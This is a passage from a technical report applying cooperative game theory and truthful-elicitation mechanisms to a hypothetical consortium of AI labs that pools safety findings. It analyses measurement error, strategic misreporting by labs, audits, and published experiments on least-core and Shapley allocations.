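The bound depends on the largest error among all the coalitions, which is usually much bigger than a typical one. The table is for independent, normally distributed errors. The last column shows how many times the consortium would have to measure each coalition's value to have a 95 per cent chance that every average is within 20 of the true value, if a single measurement has a standard deviation of 40.

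| Coalitions measured | Median of the largest error, in standard deviations | Limit that holds for all errors 95 per cent of the time | Measurements per coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 16 |
| 6 (three labs) | 1.60 | 2.63 | 28 |
| 62 (six labs) | 2.54 | 3.34 | 45 |
| 1.1 trillion (40 teams) | 7.2 | 7.5 | about 230 |

Averaging m measurements divides the standard deviation by √m. For six coalitions, 2.63 × 40/√m must be at most 20, which requires 28 measurements of each coalition, or 168 in total. Six labs with the same margin would need 2,790, mostly because they form 62 coalitions. The number of measurements per coalition rises only from 28 to 45. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of measurements.

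Random errors also tend to make a pool look less stable than it is. The least-core value is the highest of the bounds set by the balanced collections, and an overestimate in any of them can raise it. Errors that average to zero for each coalition therefore raise e_w on average or leave it unchanged.

*Distributionally robust stability of payoff allocations in stochastic coalitional games* (Pantazis, Franci and colleagues, 2023) offers a guarantee that also weakens as the number of coalitions grows. In its method, each coalition collects samples of its uncertain value and considers every probability distribution within a chosen distance of those samples. The allocation must give the coalition at least the highest average value under any of these distributions. If each coalition's set of distributions contains the true one with 99 per cent confidence, and the samples are independent, the confidence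 that all 62 sets do so is about 54 per cent.

Tests of the method on a three-player game used 500 simulations for each sample size. With a distance of 0.3, the required payments were high enough in every simulation once each coalition had at least 10 samples. With a distance of 0.03, they were still too low in a small fraction of simulations with 500 samples. But the larger distance requires higher payments to every coalition, and a pool with little margin may not have enough value to cover them. The method also assumes that v(N) is certain.

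If e* is exactly zero, no algorithm can find a stable division with more than 80 per cent reliability from a finite number of noisy measurements, as Tran, Ta and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning the Expected Core of Strictly Convex Stochastic Cooperative Games*. They construct two games whose measurements look almost identical but whose cores do not overlap. In the shared-access game, e* is zero when the sharing cost k is 50.

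If each player's marginal contribution rises by at least a fixed amount as coalitions grow, the algorithm finds a stable division with high probability. The general bound on the number of samples grows with the fifteenth power of the number of players, and six to the fifteenth power is about 470 billion. Under an extra condition, the bound grows with the fifth power, and the number of samples needed in simulations with up to 10 players grew at roughly that rate. For six labs, measuring all 62 coalitions would be better than using this algorithm.

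### Stable on average or in every outcome

The values may also change after the labs sign, for example because a new model makes some findings much more useful. Suppose A and B together turn out to be worth either 120 or 240, with equal probability. The average is 180, so a division that pays them 220 is stable on average. But half the time, when they are worth 240, they would gain 20 by leaving.

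The right stability test depends on when labs can leave. Grabisch and Lorenzini distinguish agreements that players judge before the outcome is known from those that must also withstand objections afterwards. If the contract binds all members for its full term, stability on average may be enough. If a lab can leave once it has seen the results, the division must also be stable in the outcome that occurs.

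Labs may also disagree about which outcomes are likely. *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games* (2026) covers players with different beliefs, including beliefs too vague to express as exact probabilities. For this case, Grabisch and Lorenzini report a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for a contract to be stable.

In *Probably approximately correct stability of allocations in uncertain coalitional games*, Pantazis, Fele and colleagues (2023) consider the stricter test when members keep their samples private. They define the instability of an allocation as the probability that a new outcome gives at least one coalition a reason to leave. The instability of the whole estimated core is the probability that a new outcome gives a coalition a reason to leave at least one of the core's allocations. This probability is at least as high as the instability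 of any single allocation in the core, so a bound on it is useful if the labs have not yet chosen one.

Each member independently samples possible outcomes and, for each one, works out the value of every coalition it could join. With six labs, each lab works out 31 values per sample. The division must pay each coalition at least the highest value any of its members has found for it. The theorem limits the risk that each member's coalitions will object to a new outcome, and adds these risks together.

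The general formula for a single allocation requires about 560 samples from each of three labs, or 1,800 from each of six, to keep the total risk at 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Pantazis and colleagues also derive bounds that apply once the data are in, which are tighter if only a few samples determine the result.

The pool may be worth too little to cover the highest observed value. If the joint value of A and B varied with a standard deviation of 40, the highest of their 1,120 samples would typically be about 310, more than the 300 the whole pool is worth, so the estimated core would be empty. For such cases, the paper allows payments below some observed values and derives a risk bound that depends on how many samples required an exception. Like the other 2023 paper, it assumes a known v(N).

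Sakr, Araldo and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investment under Revenue Uncertainty Based on Stochastic Coalitional Game Theory*, let v(N) vary and accept some risk of instability. In their model, a network operator and several service providers pay for shared computing equipment before they know their revenues. Each player receives a fixed percentage of the full coalition's earnings. Sakr and colleagues use the smallest margin of any coalition to calculate how far each player's revenue can deviate from its average before the agreement may become unstable.

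The same calculation works for the three labs if each lab's benefit deviates by the same amount in every coalition, including when it is alone. A, B and C would receive 40, 33 1/3 and 26 2/3 per cent of v(N), and the pool would be stable as long as no lab's deviation exceeded about 28.6. If the deviations are independent with a standard deviation of 10, the chance of stability is at least 68 per cent whatever the shape of their distribution, and at least 98 per cent if they are normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 30, the lower bound that holds for any shape of distribution is zero.

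Sakr and colleagues have the same problem. Their bound approaches certainty when the providers are similar in size, but can become uninformative when revenues vary widely. They then calculate the probability that every player at least makes a profit. This is a much weaker guarantee for a safety consortium, because a lab can benefit from the pool and still do better in a smaller group.

### Values predicted by a model

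Since tests are expensive, a consortium might measure some coalitions and train a model to predict the value of the rest. Wang, Yang and Jia (2021), in *Improving Cooperative Game Theory-Based Data Valuation via Data Utility Learning*, do this for training data, where the value of a set of examples is the accuracy of a model trained on it. They drew 15 examples, which have 32,768 possible subsets, from a standard dataset of iris flowers. They measured some of these subsets and trained a small neural network on them to predict the values of the others. With about 500 measured subsets, adding the predictions made the least-core estimates much more accurate.

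The theorem extends the probable least core to a mixture of measured and predicted values. Including predictions raises both the shortfall allowed for each coalition and the fraction of coalitions that may exceed it. Suppose each prediction is within 1 per cent of the true value, 90 per cent of the sampled values are predictions, and the allowed shortfall starts at 5 per cent of the largest coalition value. The allowed shortfall rises only to 5.9 per cent, but the fraction of coalitions that may exceed it rises by 18 percentage points, which is another 11 coalitions if there are six labs.

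With predictions for all 62 coalitions, the basic bound is stronger. If every prediction is off by at most 1 per cent of v(N), and v(N) is known, no coalition's excess is more than 2 per cent of v(N) above e*. But it is hard to know that every prediction is that accurate. Wang and colleagues assume that each prediction has a small probability of a larger error, and these probabilities add up. With 1,000 predictions and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error in each, the probabilities total 1, which leaves no guarantee.

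If the labs exchange findings but not payments, errors in the estimated values can affect which groups they prefer to join. In *Noise Robust Core-stable Coalitions of Hedonic Games*, Trivedi and Hemachandra (2021) study such preferences when random noise scales each group's value up or down. They ask how likely a grouping that looks stable in the noisy data is to be stable in reality. For two players and two possible noise levels, this probability is never below 0.62. With three or more noise levels, finding the lowest possible probability is computationally hard.

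### Errors that repetition cannot remove

Averaging reduces only errors that differ from one measurement to the next. If all the labs use the same benchmark and it misses a class of failures, repeating the measurement will not reveal them. The statistical guarantees above assume that the samples represent the true values, so collecting more data with the same bias would only make the consortium more confident in the wrong numbers.

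A large bias can do little harm if it raises the estimates for all coalitions in proportion. Suppose graders overstate the value of every finding by 25 per cent. They would value the coalition of A and B at 225 instead of 180, an error more than twice the limit of 20. But the only change is that C pays A 25 instead of 20. The smallest loss to any departing group falls from 40 to 35, so the pool remains stable.

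A bias that affects some labs more than others is more dangerous. Suppose A has another 40 findings, unknown to B and C, about failures that the benchmark does not test. A shares them, so every lab now has 140 findings, but the consortium still calculates payments from the 100 that the benchmark covers. Without rivalry, this gives no group a reason to leave, because A and any partners would have the extra findings either way, and a group without A would lose them.

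Rivalry changes the result. Suppose r = 0.4, so that each lab loses 0.4 times the average number of findings its rivals hold. According to the benchmark, C should pay A 20, and any departing group would lose at least 12. In fact, A, B and C receive 104, 84 and 64. A and B together get 188 but could get 192 by excluding C, and A and C together get 168 but could get 172 by excluding B. A has helped its competitors with 40 findings and received nothing for them.

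A stable division exists in which B pays A about 27 and C pays A about 47, and any group that left would lose at least 22. The labs cannot find those payments from the benchmark, however often they run it, because it does not contain the necessary information.

A second benchmark, built by people who had not seen the first, could reveal some of the gap. If the two gave different coalition values, at least one would be wrong, and η for the worse benchmark would be at least half the largest difference. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because both could miss the same failures. The consortium could also invite labs to propose tests for failures that the benchmark omits. Lab A would have good reason to do so, but the others would need a way to check that its 40 findings were real.

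## Contributions that cannot be verified

The errors discussed so far in the coalition values have been unintentional, but a lab whose payoff depends on those values also has a reason to distort them. The least core does not prevent this, because the linear program uses the values the labs supply, and its solution satisfies the inequalities for those values whether or not they are true.

A lab could mislead the consortium by overstating its outside option, entering the same findings more than once, padding its library with invented findings, or withholding findings, probably the most damaging ones.

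### Overstating an outside option

In the shared-access game, C is worth 40 alone and receives 80 under the least core. Suppose it claims to be worth 60 alone, perhaps by citing a private contract with a testing company. Two inequalities now determine its share:

> x(A) + x(B) + e ≥ 180
>
> x(C) + e ≥ 60

The three shares add up to 300, so adding the inequalities gives 300 + 2e ≥ 240, or e ≥ −30. The other inequalities allow e = −30, and at that value C must receive exactly 90, leaving 210 for A and B. C now pays the others 10 instead of 20. The nucleolus gives A 115 and B 95, so each of them loses 5.

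C keeps half of any exaggeration, up to a claimed value of 120. At that claim, C would receive 120, and A and B would have only the 180 they could get without C. The reported values would still pass every test for a stable division. C can therefore take the entire margin that keeps A and B in the pool.

A and B have less reason to exaggerate their stand-alone values. A would have to overstate its value by more than 20 to gain anything, and B by more than 10. But they could overstate their value as a pair. If they claimed 200 instead of 180 while C exaggerated by claiming 60, C would again receive 80, but the reported margin would be 20 instead of 40, which could make a sound pool look fragile.

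Measuring the values in trials does not solve the problem if the labs supply the data for each trial. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*, show this for companies that train a model together. A server retrains the model on many subsets of the data to work out what each company contributed. A dishonest company secretly improves its data in runs where a good result raises its score and spoils it in runs where a good result would lower its score. In experiments with three companies, this raised the attacker's Shapley value by up to 210 per cent.

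Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy that divides the value between companies using only runs in which each participating company supplies its whole dataset. A company then has no reason to tamper if it believes its full dataset gives the best result. But the method cannot show whether the company left data out of that dataset from the start.

### Entering the same findings twice

In the fixed-credit game, C receives 23 1/3. Suppose it enters its 40 findings under two names, C1 and C2, and the consortium treats them as separate members. The pool still holds 100 distinct findings, but C1 could now leave with A while C2 leaves with B:

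> x(A) + x(C1) + e ≥ 80
>
> x(B) + x(C2) + e ≥ 70

Adding these gives 100 + 2e ≥ 150, so e is at least 25, up from 16 2/3. The same holds with C1 and C2 exchanged. At e = 25, all four of these inequalities hold with equality, which means that both accounts receive the same amount. Two other inequalities limit that amount:

> x(C1) + 25 ≥ 40
>
> x(A) + x(B) + 25 ≥ 90

Each account must receive at least 15, and A and B together must receive at least 65. C's total is therefore between 30 and 35, and the nucleolus sets it at 33 1/3. C gains because the program counts C's library twice, once in a breakaway group with A and once in a group with B, although C could join only one.

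A sponsor would lose even more, because C's 40 extra duplicate entries would raise the subsidy needed to stabilise the game from 50 to 90.

The trick works only if C copies its library. If C divided the library evenly into two accounts with 20 different findings each, its total would stay at 23 1/3. In the shared-access game, copying would leave C worse off, because the consortium would count each account as another user of the pool. Under the least core, each account would pay 30 for access, so C would pay 60 instead of 20. C would learn nothing new through the second account and would end up with 40, no more than it has alone.

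### Protection against false names

*Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) studies settings where players can join under any number of names. In one example, a project needs three skills to succeed. One player has one skill and another has the other two, so the least core gives each player half the payoff. If the second player registers its two skills under separate names, each of the three names receives a third, and that player's total rises to two-thirds. Splitting the contribution increases the player's payoff here because every part is essential.

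No rule that distributes the full value and treats interchangeable players equally can prevent this, because those two requirements alone force a division into halves before the split and thirds after it.

Players can also gain by merging. Suppose skill a is worth 1 in combination with either b or c. If three players have one skill each, the least core gives everything to the owner of a, because the owners of b and c can replace each other. If the owners of b and c pose as one player, they together receive half.

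One solution is to calculate a payment for each skill and give each player the sum for the skills it declares. A player's total then doesn't depend on the names it uses, but hiding a skill can increase it. A player with both b and c receives nothing if it declares both, and half if it declares only one. Similarly, a lab with two methods for detecting the same failure could receive more by disclosing only one.

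Yokoo and colleagues propose the anonymity-proof core, which adds to the core's conditions a requirement that declaring more skills never lowers a player's payoff. Sometimes no payoff rule meets these conditions, even if every set of skills has a nonempty core. A least-core version always exists, but as with the ordinary least core, a group may still gain by leaving. *A Compact Representation Scheme for Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Ohta, Iwasaki and Yokoo, 2006) adds a version of the nucleolus that always gives a single answer.

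The theory also assumes that nobody can claim a skill they lack or declare the same skill under two names, so it does not cover C's copied library.

### Payments that resist copying

*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) considers two sellers with identical data. The Shapley value gives each seller half of the revenue, but a seller can get two-thirds by listing its data twice. The paper's remedy is to pay less for data that resembles other data on sale. This limits the gain from copying but also penalises two labs that independently find the same flaw, even though the second discovery is useful evidence that the flaw is real.

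Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, study games with diminishing returns, such as the fixed-credit game. They prove that entering a copy never lowers a player's Shapley payoff and can raise it. Under the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's marginal contribution over all coalitions with equal weight, one copy leaves the player's total payoff unchanged, and further copies never increase it.

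The Banzhaf value achieves this by dropping the requirement that payments add up to v(N). The table compares the rules when C enters its library twice in the fixed-credit game.

| Rule | C with one account | C with two accounts | Total paid, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least core | 23 1/3 | 30 to 35 | 100, 100 |
| Shapley value | 23 1/3 | 28 1/3 | 100, 100 |
| Banzhaf value | 22.5 | 22.5 | 97.5, 90 |
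| Banzhaf value, scaled up to pay out 100 | 23.1 | 25 | 100, 100 |

Under the plain Banzhaf value, C gains nothing, but A and B each lose 3.75 and nobody receives the difference. Scaling the payments up to 100 makes copying profitable again.

Another approach is to group copies before calculating each provider's value. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) tested this with eight simulated data providers. Under the Shapley value, a provider that spread copies of its data over several accounts received 1.74 times its honest payment. When the system grouped matching examples and valued each group as one player, the figure fell to 0.96.

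Grouping did not help when a provider divided its data among three accounts without copying any. The provider still received about 1.6 times its honest payment unless the system knew who owned each account. Grouping data too loosely raised this figure to 1.84 because it merged examples from unrelated providers.

A consortium of six well-known companies could require each to join once, under its legal name. False names are a greater risk if the players are 40 teams, or if members can also contribute through subsidiaries and contractors.

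### Padding and withholding

Suppose C adds 20 invented findings to its library in the shared-access game. The pool now appears to hold 120 distinct findings, and its reported value rises to 360. Instead of paying 20, C receives 6 2/3, a gain of 26 2/3. B pays 13 1/3, and A's compensation falls from 20 to 6 2/3. Overstating its stand-alone value by 20 gained C only 10. Padding the library gains more because it raises the reported value of every coalition that includes C.

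Withholding findings lowers a developer's payment. Suppose A withholds 10 of the 30 findings that only it has. Under the least core, A then receives 6 2/3 instead of 20, a loss of 13 1/3, or 1 1/3 per withheld finding. Under free sharing, A would lose nothing by withholding them, because it knows its own findings either way. Least-core payments therefore give A some reason to disclose.

But the incentive is too weak. Each finding is worth 2 to the rest of the pool because two other labs use it, yet A would withhold any finding if it stood to lose between 1 1/3 and 2 by disclosing it. Disclosing the most damaging findings would probably cause far larger losses, and the consortium pays no more for them if it counts every finding equally. Paying more for severe findings would help, but it would also make inventing such findings more profitable.

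Labs can also understate what they are willing to contribute in future. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) covers three models in which participants report how much data they are prepared to collect. In two of the models, participants have no reason to lie. In the third, a participant can understate its willingness so that others collect more, then collect more than it promised and benefit from their extra work.

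### Scoring reports against each other

Peer prediction rewards honest reports when nobody can check them against the truth. It scores each report by how well it predicts what others report. Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, apply it to whole datasets as follows:

1. The buyer chooses an unknown quantity θ that all the datasets should shed light on, and sets the initial probability p(θ) of each possible value.
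2. Every provider submits a dataset.
3. For each provider, the buyer calculates how that dataset alone would change the probabilities, and how all the other datasets together would change them.
4. The provider's score is the logarithm of

> sum over θ of p(θ given its data) × p(θ given the others' data) / p(θ)

5. The buyer rescales the scores so that no payment is negative and the total stays within the budget.

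Suppose θ is whether a new type of attack works on most models, and both answers are equally likely at first. The probability that it does is 80 per cent based on A's tests and 90 per cent based on the other labs' tests. The sum is (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1)/0.5 = 1.48, which gives A a score of 0.39. If A reversed its results, the sum would be 0.52 and the score −0.65. A dataset with no information would score zero.

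A does not know what the others have found, but its own results suggest that theirs will support the same conclusion. It therefore expects an honest report to score highest, provided the others are honest too. The proof also requires that the buyer can calculate the probabilities from each dataset, that the datasets are related only through θ, and that each provider has only one account.

This payment is separate from the least-core division, so the consortium would need to fund it. In the shared-access game, the consortium could redirect up to 40 according to the scores before any group gained by leaving, but it has no such margin in the fixed-credit game.

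Chen, Shen and Zheng acknowledge a weakness in the rescaling step. Because no payment is negative, someone with no real data can earn money by submitting fake data, and can earn more by opening several accounts. If scores ranged from −1 to 1, a dataset with no information would receive half the maximum payment.

*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for initial probabilities by comparing each dataset's statistical distribution with that of the others. In one test, a participant's average penalty rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011 when it added 500 sentences written by a small language model to its 500 genuine ones. With 2,500 of each, the penalty rose from 0.00003 to 0.0005.

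The theorem for this version is less informative than the experiments. It shows that the gain from lying is at most 0.01 when the method compares two sets of 50 reports, but an honest participant's expected penalty is at most 0.01 anyway. The experiments used a model with about a billion parameters to write the fake data, and frontier labs could produce far more convincing fakes. The method also assumes that all the data come from the same distribution, so a lab whose models fail in unusual ways could look like one that had invented its data.

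Severity labels create another difficulty. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) shows that people who must reduce detailed information to a few categories may have a reason to misreport borderline cases. A lab with an incident just above the threshold for "severe" might call it moderate because it expects others to do so. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, instead ask participants to rank items and reward them for agreeing on which of two ranks higher. They prove that honest ranking is the best response to honest peers under a broad class of models. This could work for incidents that several labs have studied.

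### Rare incidents and collusion

Many of the most important incidents involve only one lab. If the other labs' data are unrelated to whether lab A's incident occurred, they leave the initial probabilities unchanged. The sum in the scoring formula is then exactly 1, and A's score is zero whatever it reports. Even a small downside to disclosure would be enough to make A keep quiet. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that a participant whose information is unrelated to its peers' reports can do at least as well by always giving the same answer. A proof in *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) includes a similar step, in which a sole contributor can invent its data without lowering its expected payment.

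Even when two participants' reports are related, there may be too few of them to reward honesty. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) studies payment rules under which distorting a report never raises its expected reward and unrelated reports earn nothing on average. If the participants have three or fewer cases in common, no such rule can reward honesty. With four or five cases and yes-or-no reports, exactly one rule works, apart from changes of scale. A rule that varies the number of cases can work with fewer than three on average, but it sometimes needs more. Two labs may never have four serious incidents of the same type in common, though they might easily have hundreds of jailbreak tests.

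Peer prediction also assumes that the labs do not coordinate. In the example with the new type of attack, suppose they all agree to submit invented results that put the probability at 99 per cent. Each then scores 0.67, compared with A's honest score of 0.39. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that, in general, honest reporting may not be the equilibrium with the highest payoff.

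Side payments make collusion easier because the colluders need to gain only as a group, not each individually. *It Takes Two* (2024) defines collusion by this total gain in its analysis of peer prediction. A consortium that uses the least core already has a way to transfer value between members, and six companies would not find it hard to coordinate.

### Three ways to check a contribution

A consortium could check contributions directly by having another lab reproduce a finding on its own model, hiring an outside evaluator to audit the labs, or using a sealed evaluation. In a sealed evaluation, the labs submit encrypted data to a system that reveals only an agreed result, such as the number of findings two libraries have in common.

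| Problem | Reproduction on another model | Outside audit | Sealed evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated outside option | No | Partly, from libraries and contracts | Only the size and overlap of libraries |
| Duplicated findings | No, because a copy works too | Yes, with ownership records | Exact copies; reworded ones need a similarity test |
| Invented findings | Often, but a failure is ambiguous | Yes, with access to the original model and logs | Only if it runs the finding on a model |
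| Withheld findings | No | Sometimes, with access to internal records | No |

Reproduction works best against padding. If C's 20 invented findings cannot be reproduced on the other labs' models, C can claim that they affect only its own model. The consortium can avoid settling this by paying only for findings that another lab can reproduce, but it would then pay nothing for a real incident that depended on one lab's system, even if the others could learn from it.

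An audit does not have to cover every entry. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (2025) cites earlier work showing that occasional comparison with the truth can be enough to make honest reporting worthwhile. If an auditor examined each entry with 10 per cent probability, it would have an 88 per cent chance of checking at least one of C's 20 invented findings. The auditor could also confirm how many findings C really holds, but not what a future partner would pay for them.

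Sealed evaluation is most useful before the labs agree to pool anything. It would let A and B learn that their libraries have 20 findings in common without showing each other the contents. The labs could also publish cryptographic fingerprints of their libraries in advance, so that nobody could later add a competitor's finding and claim to have had it already. But counting encrypted entries would not show whether the jailbreaks in them are real. To check that, the system would have to run each entry on a model, which requires the cooperation of that model's owner.

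### Reports that never arrive

Withheld findings are the hardest to detect because the pool contains nothing to reproduce, compare or decrypt. An auditor has to search the lab's own records, and a lab that expects this may keep fewer records.

Penalties for withholding must also be larger than penalties for padding. Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a lab 10, and an auditor working inside the lab, as some evaluators now do, would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If the lab would also bear the original cost of 10 on discovery, the fine must exceed 90 to make disclosure the better choice. A lab that invents 20 findings is much more likely to be caught, so a smaller fine relative to its gain would deter it.

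Independent testing can provide indirect evidence of withholding. Suppose an outside team finds 20 flaws in A's model, and A had reported only 12 of them. A may have hidden the other eight, or it may never have found them. Only A's internal records could show which, and a fine for withholding would require proof that A knew about the flaws.

Heavy fines can also discourage labs from looking for problems, because a lab cannot withhold an incident it never discovered. A consortium could reduce this risk by paying labs partly for the testing they do, whatever it reveals. An auditor can verify how much computing time a lab spent on red-teaming more easily than whether the lab reported everything it found.

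## Controlled experiments on computed allocations and human bargaining

Some researchers have tested these divisions by computing payoffs for simulated participants, which stay in the pool however little they receive. Others have paid people to bargain in small groups and recorded whom the bargainers included and how they split the money. None of the experiments below involved AI companies with real findings to protect.

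### Sampled least cores on public datasets

In their 2021 experiments, Yan and Procaccia first treated the features of a dataset as players. A coalition's value was the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on those features alone. Across three datasets, the classifiers predicted the party of members of Congress from their votes, detected breast cancer from image measurements, and identified the origin of wines from their chemistry. The datasets were small enough for Yan and Procaccia to train a model on every combination of features and find the true e*. They then solved the program again with a small random sample of coalitions. Over ten repeats, the sampled solutions met the least-core condition for nearly all coalitions. For the nucleolus, most coalitions failed the equivalent test even with large samples.

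The least-core result is less reassuring than it sounds, because e* in these games is large. Guessing gets about half the answers right when there are two parties, so each feature is worth at least about 0.5 alone, while all the features together are worth at most 1. Yan and Procaccia used 11 features from the voting data, according to a 2023 replication by Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado, so the single features give

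> e* ≥ (11 × 0.5 − 1)/11 ≈ 0.41

A group of features therefore passes the test even if it receives 0.41 less than its value. Equal shares, which can be set without training any model, would pass for every group of seven or more features (27 per cent of all groups), provided no group is more accurate than the full set.

Yan and Procaccia also valued individual data points in a set of 200 synthetic points and a set of 600 photographs of dogs and fish. They ran the least core and two Shapley estimators on the same number of coalition values, from 5,000 to 50,000, then removed the points each method ranked highest and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell most when they followed the least core's ranking, by a clear margin on the synthetic data and a slight one on the photographs.

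On the synthetic data, the faster Shapley estimator needed 2.17 million coalition values to settle, and even the largest budget was only 2.3 per cent of that. The comparison therefore favours the least core when coalition values are scarce.

### What a replication could reproduce

Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado repeated these tests in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*. They reproduced the sampling result almost exactly, using 1 to 15 per cent of the coalitions and two scores besides accuracy. The results on individual data points replicated less well.

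On the photographs, the least core's advantage in finding the best points was about half a percentage point, which the researchers considered inconclusive. With a budget of 5,000, a Shapley estimator did better. On the synthetic data, leave-one-out, which values each point by how much accuracy falls without it, did about as well as both methods and needed only one coalition value per point.

Yan and Procaccia reported that clean data received a larger share of the value as noise increased, but when Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado repeated the test, its share barely changed. They added noise to 20 per cent of the training points and checked how many of these were among the 20 per cent with the lowest payoffs. Random guessing would find a fifth of them. Even when the noise was three times the data's standard deviation, less than half of the noisy points were in the lowest-paid group under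 either the least core or the Shapley estimator.

The replication also tested the methods on emails with deliberately wrong spam labels. It did not reproduce the original result with accuracy as the value function. With average precision or the F1 score, two other measures of a classifier's quality, the least core performed as originally reported. However, the Shapley estimator matched or beat it and was about 50 per cent better at detecting the wrong labels. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado conclude that the choice of scoring function is crucial and say they would use a version of the Shapley value to find bad data.

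They also doubt that such values are suitable for setting payments. Most points receive a value close to zero, and because model training is partly random, retraining can change the ranking of many points. A consortium of six labs would have far fewer shares to tell apart. But if it paid for individual findings, it would face the same problem and could not rely on low payoffs to identify worthless entries.

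### Voting games and chatbot ratings

Gemp and colleagues tested the Core Lagrangian on 2,500 voting games with 100 players each. Every player had a random weight from 1 to 100, and a coalition earned 1 if its total weight reached a quota and nothing otherwise. The quotas ranged from 10 to 90 per cent of the expected total weight. Given the same running time, the Core Lagrangian usually found a division with a smaller maximum excess than a linear program with 500 to 16,000 sampled coalitions. The linear program sometimes did better when the quota was close to half the total weight.

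Gemp and colleagues estimated the largest excess from a sample of 50,000 coalitions, which can miss small ones. With a quota of 10 per cent, six of the heaviest players can usually win alone. Under equal shares, they would receive 0.06 and have an excess of 0.94. But the smallest coalition in a uniform sample of 50,000 would have about 30 members, so the estimated largest excess would be only about 0.7.

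Gemp and colleagues compared stability across conditions in smaller games, solving 10,000 voting games with 15 players for each setting. Pools were unstable when the quota was low, since many groups could win without the rest, and stable when it was so high that only the grand coalition was likely to win. For a fixed quota, more variation in the players' weights made the pool less stable. The safety certificate fits this pattern, since an equal split would be stable if the certificate required findings from all three labs instead of any two.

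Other experiments used games in which each linked pair of players gains or loses a fixed amount by being in the same coalition. If every link is a gain, the core is nonempty. In 32-player games where about 60 per cent of the links were gains, stability was lowest when the amounts varied widely and each pair had a 40 to 70 per cent chance of being linked. A consortium whose members help some partners and harm others could also be hard to keep stable, although real links between labs would not be random.

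In the data-removal test, the least core identified more influential points than the Shapley value did for house prices and diabetes. The Shapley value did better on Chatbot Arena, a dataset of 33,000 human votes on which of two language models gave the better answer. The players there were 1,000 of the votes, and their value depended on how well ratings fitted to them predicted 10,000 other votes. Removing the votes that the Shapley value ranked highest worsened the predictions more than removing those that the least core ranked highest.

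This is the only test that concerns language model evaluation, but it does not show that the Shapley value would keep a consortium together better than the least core would. Removal tests measure how much each data point matters to a model. Yan and Procaccia point out that this should favour the Shapley value, which measures individual importance, over the least core, which concerns groups.

### Four organisations pooling attack records

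The closest match to a safety consortium is a simulation by Ni, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem*. In it, a cloud provider, an online shop, a university and a bank train a model to detect network intrusions through federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model without showing each other their raw data. Ni and colleagues divided a public dataset of network attacks so that each organisation saw different threats. The university, for example, saw many attempts to guess passwords on file servers.

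The profit to be divided is proportional to the model's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks that the model catches. With four participants, Ni and colleagues could train a model for each of the 15 possible groups. These are some of the scores:

| Group | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Cloud provider | 0.4874 |
| University | 0.4554 |
| Bank | 0.2784 |
| Cloud provider and university | 0.7029 |

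They compared three ways of dividing the profit.

| Rule | Basis for payment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data volume | Number of records supplied | The cloud provider receives 48.17 per cent, far more than the shop, whose data are better |
| Leave-one-out | Fall in the score when one organisation leaves | The bank receives more than the university |
| Least core | Smallest possible largest excess | The university receives more than under leave-one-out |

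Ni and colleagues argue that the least core rightly favours the university, because the university could form a strong breakaway group with the cloud provider, while the bank can do little alone. They also write that the least core ensures no participant has an incentive to break away.

The scores contradict that assurance. The separate scores of the cloud provider, the university and the bank add up to 1.2212, but no F1 score can exceed 1. Even if the shop scored 0 alone and the full model scored 1, e* would be at least (1.2212 − 1)/4, or about 0.055, so the core is empty.

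The explanation for the university's payoff is also doubtful. Together, the cloud provider and the university score 0.7029, but their separate scores add up to 0.9428. In a game where each group divides a single profit, this pair would lose by working together. Its inequality adds something to the two separate ones only if

> 0.7029 − e > 0.9428 − 2e

which requires e to exceed 0.24. So either the pair had no effect on the university's payoff, or the most dissatisfied groups could gain almost a quarter of the highest possible profit, or more, by leaving. The separate scores alone could explain why the university does better than the bank.

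### A hospital example with every value

Ni and colleagues also simulate three medical units that hold different information about the same patients. One has their age and sex, a general clinic has six other measurements, and a cardiology unit has five. The model's value is its recall, the share of people with heart disease that it identifies. All seven recall values are multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the test set had 28 such people. The values below, in multiples of 1/28, are from the run that Ni and colleagues describe in detail.

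| Group | Patients identified | Excess under the least core | Excess under the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex unit | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| General clinic | 17 | 10 | 10 |
| Cardiology | 23 | 10 | 11 |
| Age and sex unit, clinic | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| Age and sex unit, cardiology | 22 | 5 | 5 |
| Clinic, cardiology | 23 | 3 | 4 |
| All three | 24 | 0 | 0 |

The least core gives the three units 4, 7 and 13, while the Shapley value gives them 5, 7 and 12, a difference of one patient. The difference persisted across random seeds, so it is probably not due to chance in training, but it is small compared with the instability under both rules. Every unit could gain 10 by leaving, so a sponsor would have to add 30 to a pool worth 24 to make them willing to stay.

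Ni and colleagues say that cardiology receives more because it is indispensable for high recall. In this run, each of the three units receives a least-core payoff equal to its separate score minus 10, and no pair affects the result.

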